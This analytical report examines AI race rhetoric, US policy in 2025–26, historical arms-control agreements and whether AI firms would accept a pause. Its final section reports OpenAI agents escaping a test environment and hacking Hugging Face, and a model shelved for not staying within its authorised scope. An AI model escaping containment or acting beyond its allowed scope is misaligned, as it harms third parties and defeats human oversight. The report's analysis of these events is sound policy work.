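The players' reaction to their opponent's move resembles the two-state model, in which a state's choice depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do. But an unsafe player in this game endangered only their own payoff, so the game lacks the shared disaster that might persuade two states to stop. All the players also faced the same competition under the same description, so the game shows how people behave in a race but doesn't test whether hearing a leader call it a race changes their behavior.

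War games, like those in which the runners-up regularly turned to military conflict, are closer to the real decision because the players act as governments and companies. They are still weak evidence about framing because they usually have no comparison group. If every group plays a race, nobody can tell how the same people would have behaved if the briefing had stressed a shared danger. The designers also decide how fast AI improves, how well sabotage works and whether an agreement is possible, and each of these choices can push the players towards conflict. Players also don't face the real consequences of starting a war. Planners can use war games to find moves they had not considered, but not to estimate how likely a government is to make them.

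### American policy in 2025

Technology firms were citing the race with China to argue against regulation well before 2025. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, as Transformer recounts. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website which warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project, but one of them later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch.

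Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order and its reporting duties on his first day in office in January 2025. He then ordered a new AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and in February Vice President J. D. Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

The government asked firms for suggestions, and in March they responded with the same security language, mostly to ask for fewer rules and occasionally to ask for government testing. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and invoked it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. It argued that state laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the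 government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

The Action Plan appeared in July 2025 and opened by claiming that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It called on the government to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state regulation and buy AI faster, especially for the military. Much of this matched what the firms had asked for.

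Congress was harder to persuade. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing the race, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). Trump later issued an executive order against state AI laws, again citing the race with China, and members of both parties criticised it, according to Fortune (2026). The Senate vote is a large exception to a claim by Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who told Transformer that in Washington one could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

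### Race talk or a new administration?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes the strongest case that race talk changes policy. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that when officials equate AI leadership with national survival, the choice of how much to regulate becomes a test of patriotism, and each country removes safeguards because it fears that the other will. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", which leaves every country more exposed to the same dangers.

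Abiri also argues that the sacrifice does not bring security. It makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer. On the first condition, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, he cites research on environmental regulation, which generally found small effects on competitiveness. On the third, he expects weaker oversight to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually leave states with systems they cannot control.

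The point about short-lived leads supports a mutual limit better than it supports one country regulating alone. If a rival can catch up within months, a country that slows down can also lose its lead within months, and the rival's less careful models may spread the danger anyway. Abiri's case for domestic rules therefore depends mainly on the rules placing little burden on developers. Some probably do, such as a duty on large developers to report test results. A waiting period between generations of models would be a much greater burden.

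Whether deregulation is wise is a separate question from whether race talk caused it, and on cause the change of administration is a serious rival explanation. Trump revoked Biden's order about two months before OpenAI and Google sent in their submissions, so those submissions cannot explain the revocation. The officials also changed. According to Transformer, Trump's AI appointees had close ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel, and technology companies gave $1 million each to his inauguration fund. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder also financed groups that influenced Biden's AI policy.)

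The race framing hardly changed between the Biden and Trump administrations. Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior aides came back to China, and Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Yet his administration used the race to justify export controls and kept its reporting rules, while Trump's used it to justify removing those rules. Because both administrations used the race framing, it cannot by itself explain the change in policy.

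The two administrations also meant different things by winning. Some of Biden's officials thought the first country to reach AGI might gain a lasting advantage. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes him describing the goal as maximising use of American models on American hardware around the world. Under that definition, a safety rule that delays sales looks like a loss even if it doesn't affect who reaches AGI first.

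People also use the same argument to support opposing policies at the same time. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology, while Anthropic says the country wins by withholding chips from China. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes legislators of both parties using the race to defend very different policies. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, uses competition with China to argue against the technology companies in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*.

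A few facts still support Abiri's argument. The lobbying against the Californian bill took place under Biden, so it did not depend on Trump's election. China also loosened its rules without a change of leader. Its final measures on generative AI, published in July 2023, dropped the blanket licensing proposed in an earlier draft, although they kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri links this to competition with the West, but Beijing may just have wanted economic growth. He accepts that the Chinese evidence is more circumstantial because Beijing deliberates behind closed doors.

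Race talk may also narrow the arguments politicians are willing to make. By Abiri's account, Republicans warned that regulation would lose the race, and Democrats answered that well-designed safeguards would help win it. Few argued that safety was worth some loss of position. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the supposed race also lets developers of military AI replace established safety engineering with looser standards of their own. But they also note that American engineers developed strict limits on acceptable nuclear risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not always have this effect.

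On this evidence, the change of administration explains the timing and direction of the 2025 policy better than race talk does. Race talk gave the new officials a ready justification, and it probably makes the old rules harder to restore, because anyone proposing them has to explain why the rules would not help China. OpenAI's language has shifted since then. In May 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed a global governance system that could include China, Axios reported. Some firms have since called for slower development.

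American race talk may matter more in Beijing than in Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. At a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, Sacks heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but it illustrates how the framing could raise k in China as well.

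### The directive of June 2026

Security language can also lead governments to restrict AI. In June 2026 a US security directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days. This happened under the same administration that had revoked Biden's order and opposed slowing down, so neither the party in office nor the use of security language determines whether a government will loosen or tighten its control of AI.

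The United States issued the directive alone to protect the American position, and China promised nothing in return, so it was not an agreed limit. A state with a high k can accept this kind of restriction quite easily if it thinks that a model in the wrong hands would help its rivals. The episode shows that a government can stop a leading firm's products at short notice when it sees a threat to national security, but it is much weaker evidence that the same government would stop them in exchange for a Chinese promise to do the same.

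### What the public thinks of the pace

American officials have described AI as a race for years, but most Americans think it is moving too fast. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which is Trump's stated reason for opposing a slowdown.

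Other polls also found that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the figure at 63%, and only 2% said it was advancing too slowly. Democrats and Republicans are less divided on this than their leaders' speeches suggest, although the polls differ on the size of the gap. YouGov found in the early summer that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, whereas the AP-NORC poll found that about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

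Americans also like the idea of leading in AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reported that 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public shared the White House's view of AI as a competition, but the question did not mention any trade-offs. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

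When pollsters ask people to choose between caution and speed in AI development, most people usually choose caution. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording may have increased support for caution, since few people object to being careful. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* stated the trade-off more directly in April 2026, and a majority still preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

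In the Copenhagen School's terms, the public has largely accepted that competition with China matters, but not that the US should respond by developing AI faster. Public acceptance may not be necessary, because the audience for a securitizing move can be a small group of officials, donors and legislators. The polls also can't show what Americans would think if they had never heard of a race. Someone who wants AI to slow down may want stricter rules at home but not trust China to keep an agreement.

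## How did military rivalry affect earlier limits on technology?

States have sometimes agreed to limit military technology despite distrusting their rivals. Between 1922 and 1987, competing and sometimes hostile states limited battleships, nuclear tests and long-range missiles, all of which they considered important to their defence. However, they could not agree on limits to the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union secretly broke a ban on biological weapons. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a useful comparison because it involved commercial rather than military competition.

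| Agreement | Parties | What it limited | How states checked it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Their own intelligence | Lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Proposed by the United States at the United Nations (UN) | All dangerous nuclear work | International ownership and inspection (planned) | Never took effect |
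| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, later most states | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Their own instruments | Still in force |
| Missile agreements, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Launchers for long-range missiles; defences against them | Satellites | Launcher freeze expired in 1977; the United States left the treaty on defences in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Most states | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force, despite Soviet violations |
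| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections on site, then intelligence | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Now every UN member | Ozone-depleting chemicals | National reports and measurements of the air | Still in force |

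### Inspection first or disarmament first

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the materials, plants and processes needed to make them. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the panel relied on this ownership more than on inspections, and it left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

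Baruch presented the plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons. States would discuss how to enforce the ban only after the treaty had come into effect.

The order of steps in each plan left one side vulnerable. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to submit to outside control while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union had stopped its own project, at a time when American troops were going home and Soviet troops remained in Europe. The veto mattered to the Soviet Union for a similar reason. Most UN members were politically closer to the United States, so the Soviet Union expected to lose any vote on its conduct if it had no veto.

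The Soviet position on inspection later softened, at least on paper. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. These bodies would sit within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. A few weeks earlier, a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper article reproduced by Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

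The two sides disagreed over the order of steps in the Baruch Plan, but a better order might not have saved it, because at least one side probably did not want an agreement at all. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. A Soviet diplomat also told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside control.

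Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it appeared to lock in American dominance. They expect rivals to see a similar AI proposal as unfair. A freeze on new frontier models would seem unfair for the same reason if one country were clearly ahead when the freeze began.

### What military rivals agreed to limit

The Washington treaty preserved the American and British advantage in battleships, but Japan signed it anyway. It set battleship tonnage at a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. Japan could not afford an open race with the United States, which had the money and shipyards to build far more. In return for accepting the lower limit, Japan also got a promise from the United States and Britain not to strengthen many of their Pacific bases. A weaker state may therefore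 accept an unequal limit if it expects to fall further behind without one.

The treaty provided no inspections, but Vaynman and Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that navies could rely on ordinary intelligence because large guns, heavy armour and special engines set a warship apart from a merchant ship. The treaty also capped the size of each cruiser at 10,000 tons. A cruiser's weight was harder to check than the number of battleships, and Japan and Italy built some cruisers well above their declared weight. The treaty did not cap the number of cruisers, so navies competed in building them until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those as well. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 their government gave notice that it would leave. The treaty held back battleship building for nearly fifteen years.

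The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban in August 1963, ten months after they came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They had been discussing a ban on all tests since 1958 but could not agree on how to check for underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. By early 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered no more than three. They got around this disagreement by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Radioactive fallout had also become a public health issue in both countries, and the ban dealt with most of it. It did much less to slow the arms race, because both countries kept developing new warheads through underground tests for decades.

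Long-range missiles were harder to limit at first. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze, but Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Vaynman and Volpe report that the United States therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the two looked different. Military missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and launched from well-known sites above ground. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and in 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of launchers. They also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from those satellites.

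Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the change in the rockets removed an obstacle that neither the Cuban crisis nor nuclear parity could have removed. But the effects of parity and the change in the rockets are harder to separate than they suggest. In 1964 the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, so it had good reason to refuse a freeze even if inspectors could have told the rockets apart. By 1972 it had caught up, and the rockets could be told apart.

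A second agreement in 1972 restricted missile defences, so that neither country could hope to survive a nuclear war by shooting down the other's retaliation. In 1983 satellites found a large Soviet radar where the treaty did not allow one, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. The launcher freeze had a bigger weakness, since it did not count warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew.

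The INF Treaty went further and removed a whole class of weapon. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites alone could not verify compliance, and inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases. Officials on both sides worried that the inspectors would also study other weapons. They reduced this risk by ending inspections after thirteen years and relying on intelligence afterward. The politics had also changed, because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce the cost of the military competition.

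States reached these agreements despite their rivalry, but the rivalry affected what the agreements covered. States gave up battleships but kept building cruisers, and they later moved nuclear tests from the air to underground. The INF Treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. Such gaps probably made the limits easier to accept, since neither side had to stop competing. A limit on AI could shift the competition in the same way. If two countries capped training compute, for example, each would have more reason to look for methods that get better results from the same chips.

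### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons gave it a more reliable deterrent. It therefore had less to lose if the Soviet Union cheated, which made an unverified ban easier to sign.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials had suspicions but little proof of the programme's scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

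Cheating on this scale had continued for more than fifteen years, whereas the two-state model allowed at most six quarters to discover it. The convention still made biological weapons less respectable, and a government that breaks it has to hide its work. But such a norm offers little protection against a determined rival, especially when a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant.

### The Montreal Protocol

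No government expected a military advantage from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The main obstacle to limiting them was commercial. Producers in the United States opposed regulation for years, and European governments were reluctant to burden their own industries. Scientists had warned since 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 a British team reported a large seasonal hole in it over Antarctica.

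American CFC producers changed their position in 1986. They expected their own government to regulate CFCs eventually and wanted European competitors to face the same rules. DuPont, the largest producer, had also worked on substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would sell poorly unless regulation forced customers to switch. An international limit would therefore create a market for DuPont's substitutes and protect the company from cheaper rivals. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

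The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave other countries a reason to join. Members stopped buying the controlled chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them, so a country that stayed out would lose much of its market and supply. Developing countries got extra time to phase out the chemicals and, from 1990, money to help them do it. Compliance was relatively easy to check because the chemicals accumulate in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities acted.

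The threat of exclusion from markets has also helped a security agreement. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans such weapons and lets inspectors visit civilian plants. In their chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Vaynman and Volpe estimate that the companies could have lost $600 million a year if the United States had not joined the convention.

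AI firms could respond to similar incentives if the states that control advanced chips and large markets agreed on the rules. But under the Montreal Protocol, DuPont had to replace one product with another that did almost the same job, while a firm that holds back a more capable AI model may have nothing equivalent to sell. AI also differs in having military value, so a country threatened with trade measures may decide it needs its own supply of chips and models whatever the consequences.

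### When civilian and military uses look alike

Nearly every military technology has some civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the important differences between technologies are how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely each technology is used. A technology is more "distinguishable" when its military version looks different from the civilian one, follows a different path of development, is kept in different places and takes a long time to convert. It is more "integrated" when armed forces and civilian industries use it for many purposes and can adopt it cheaply.

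If the military version is hard to recognise, states need more access to catch violations. If the technology is used everywhere, such access exposes more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. These two problems produce four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with few technical obstacles | Warships and aircraft: limits checked from a distance or by restricted inspections |
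| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Only one of the five cases in the dead zone produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no means of verification. States reached agreements in 21 of the other 24 cases, although the victors of wars imposed three of those agreements on defeated countries.

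In 1967 the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials thought they could recognise a Soviet orbital bomb on their own. During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile and more widely used. A vehicle that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it, and Moscow wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Washington considered the Shuttle civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. Talks on such a ban had stalled by the time the two countries signed a second agreement on missile launchers in June 1979. The two rivals agreed to limit one strategic technology but not another at almost the same time, which is good evidence that military value alone does not determine whether rivals agree to limits.

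Later attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons also failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that the disclosures needed for cooperation could put American security at risk. Governments sometimes cite verification problems when they do not want a limit, and the administration may have had another reason to oppose this one. A year earlier it had announced that it would explore missile defences in space, and a broad ban might have hindered that work.

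The overall pattern also depends on how the researchers themselves coded the cases. They rated 23 of the 29 as strong support for the theory. Five cases are too few to establish that agreement in the dead zone is impossible. One of them, the motor vehicle, may be weak evidence about verification, because states had few reasons to want a treaty on cars and trucks.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect the signs of military use to be hidden in software, so an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings. AI also makes it faster to convert civilian technology to military use. In their chapter for Perry World House and RAND, they describe a crop-monitoring drone network that an army could use for reconnaissance or strikes with few changes, perhaps within hours. Because AI improves so many other products and weapons, an inspector could also learn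 about far more than the system being inspected. They think these problems would block controls on military AI even if the rivals were equal in power and both wanted restraint.

The 29 cases do not include AI. The data set leaves out technologies, such as electricity, that improve weapons but are not weapons themselves, and Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as one of these. Their forecast for AI rests on the logic of their theory, and the historical record supports it indirectly.

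The forecast also applies mainly to limits that restrict military AI but allow civilian AI. If two states capped the training compute of every model, inspectors would not have to determine whether each model was military or civilian. But the states would still have to find the large training runs, and the cap would be much more burdensome because it would also restrict ordinary businesses.

Technologies can also become easier to limit. Soviet and American officials put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and this happened to make later limits easier to check. Vaynman and Volpe suggest deliberately making limits on AI easier to check, for instance by requiring military systems to run on separate hardware or carry a verifiable mark. A state that wanted to cheat could leave the mark off, so the idea works only if others can find unmarked systems or if armies have their own reasons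 to comply.

They also suggest limiting behaviour instead of capability. States could agree not to attack certain targets with AI, and each would watch for the effects of an attack without inspecting anyone's software. But states could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a minor cyberattack but not for a pathogen or a system that has escaped control.

### What the successful cases had in common

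A recent scare helped bring about the test ban and the Montreal Protocol. But a scare was not enough on its own, since the Baruch Plan failed within eighteen months of Hiroshima. Parity seems to have mattered more for the missile agreements, because neither superpower had to accept permanent second place. Japan's resentment of its lower ratio under the Washington treaty was one reason that treaty did not last.

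Without much cooperation, states could check limits on things they could count or measure, such as battleships, silos, explosions in the atmosphere and CFCs in the air. The main exceptions were agreements that used inspectors, who still had something physical to examine, such as a missile or a chemical plant. The biological weapons ban had no comparable object to check, and it was the one that a major party broke on a large scale for years without being caught.

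Mutual vulnerability also made nuclear limits easier. Once each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, a few more missiles added little safety. In the two-state model, this lowers the gain from racing alone while leaving the danger high. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which tried to stop more countries from getting the bomb, became possible only when the superpowers had reached this condition and shared an interest in keeping the bomb from others. They doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what stability would mean.

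AI meets these conditions only in part. Vaynman and Volpe expect the United States and China to remain roughly level, which would remove one of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan. States can count data centres and advanced chips, but not models or algorithms. Whether the rivals are vulnerable to each other depends on what advanced AI can do. Vaynman and Volpe say their proposals would fail if the first state to reach AGI could use it to eliminate its adversaries, because the reward for cheating secretly would be too large.

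### Does the nuclear analogy mislead?

Four of the seven entries in the table concern nuclear weapons, so much of this history may not transfer to AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that the UN Secretary-General and leaders of technology companies have still compared AI to nuclear weapons, often to support an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities.

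One argument against comparing AI to nuclear technology is that the technologies themselves differ. Nuclear energy depends on a well-defined set of techniques and on particular materials that only some countries have. AI is a general-purpose technology, and a trained model is a file that someone can copy. Hatz's review of 43 studies adds that private firms lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons, and that people disagree about AI's dangers much more than they disagreed about the bomb after Hiroshima. AI also changes faster than an international agency is likely to. Governments that ignore these differences could spend years building an institution that cannot do its job.

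Vaynman and Volpe refine the objection by noting that civilian nuclear plants can conceal a weapons programme, so civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart. Inspections still worked because nuclear facilities were isolated from the rest of the economy. In 1967, West German officials discussing the Non-Proliferation Treaty feared industrial espionage, but they did not expect inspectors to learn much about other military capabilities. An inspector inside an AI company, by contrast, could learn a lot about both its products and its government customers.

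Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even if it does not provide a template to follow. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning against proposals that entrench a leader, whether or not AI resembles uranium. Differences can also be informative. For example, the isolation of nuclear plants explains why an IAEA for AI would have trouble. Hatz also points to the late 1940s, when governments seriously discussed giving an international body control over the most dangerous nuclear activities. The shock of the bomb had made people willing to consider ideas that would normally have sounded naive, but the opportunity soon passed.

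Nuclear agreements are also worth studying because they provide most of the experience states have with verifying arms control. According to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), more than a dozen international nuclear agreements have had verification requirements, compared with only two major agreements in the rest of arms control since 1945, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. Hatz reports Baker's conclusion that the difficulties of verifying AI agreements could fall to levels that states have managed before, if they focus on hardware and prepare the methods in advance.

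The critics are right about copying the IAEA, and a treaty that depended on telling military models from civilian ones would probably do no better than the anti-satellite talks. The nuclear analogy is more reliable as a guide to bargaining. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while the United States kept its bombs, and China could similarly object to inspections that began while the United States kept its lead and its export controls. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) begins to use earlier cooperation to identify which AI commitments the two countries could verify.

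## Are AI firms more willing to slow down than governments?

In the two-state model, a profit-seeking firm was harder to persuade to slow down than a moderately competitive state, because the firm would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Yet in 2026 the heads of several leading firms asked for a slower pace, and Donald Trump refused. Firms lose little by asking, so it also matters what they have given up, whether they would accept rules they could not later drop, and what they want from others in return.

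### What the firms have said

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

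In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. They did not ask it to start slowing anything down. The letter did not commit their employers to anything, although Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

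By then OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents escaped and hundreds of them joined the attack, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Nobody was hurt, but the incident helped persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the industry had to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His other reason for slowing down was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

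Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: place outside evaluators inside every frontier company, agree on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

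Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed publicly on the day the essay appeared, Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Later that month he told the UN Security Council that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

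All these statements except Zuckerberg's go much further than anything from the White House. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chinese state media also attacked Amodei's plan, partly because it left China out. China Daily compared it to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Beijing could make that objection and still accept a limit on other terms, whereas Trump denied the danger that would justify one.

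### What the firms have given up

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026, but neither stopped everything.

| Act | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Other development, at a slower pace; release of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
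| Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November | The first stage of training for its next flagship model, from November to at least January | Smaller research projects; release of finished models |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Use of a newly trained frontier model to make later models more capable | Safety and security research with the new model; all research with older ones |

OpenAI acted mainly in response to its own security failures. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, the company said in *Path to Astra* (2026). It also put a quarter of its production engineering projects on hold during a "security sprint", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI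 Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

A company that has lost control of its own agents has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about the pace of AI. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down if nothing had gone wrong. It gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, losing, at least for a time, the sales from a nearly finished model that it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the model because its own tests had found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

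Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness because no incident forced it. The company postponed pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

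Six weeks is less impressive given how fast Anthropic now works. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that it was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks and then worked for six would end up roughly where twelve weeks at the old pace would have taken it. Anthropic did not stop completely, either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that it released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

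The stock market is a poor measure of what the delay cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. Investors also already knew about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed in its IPO filing of 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month".

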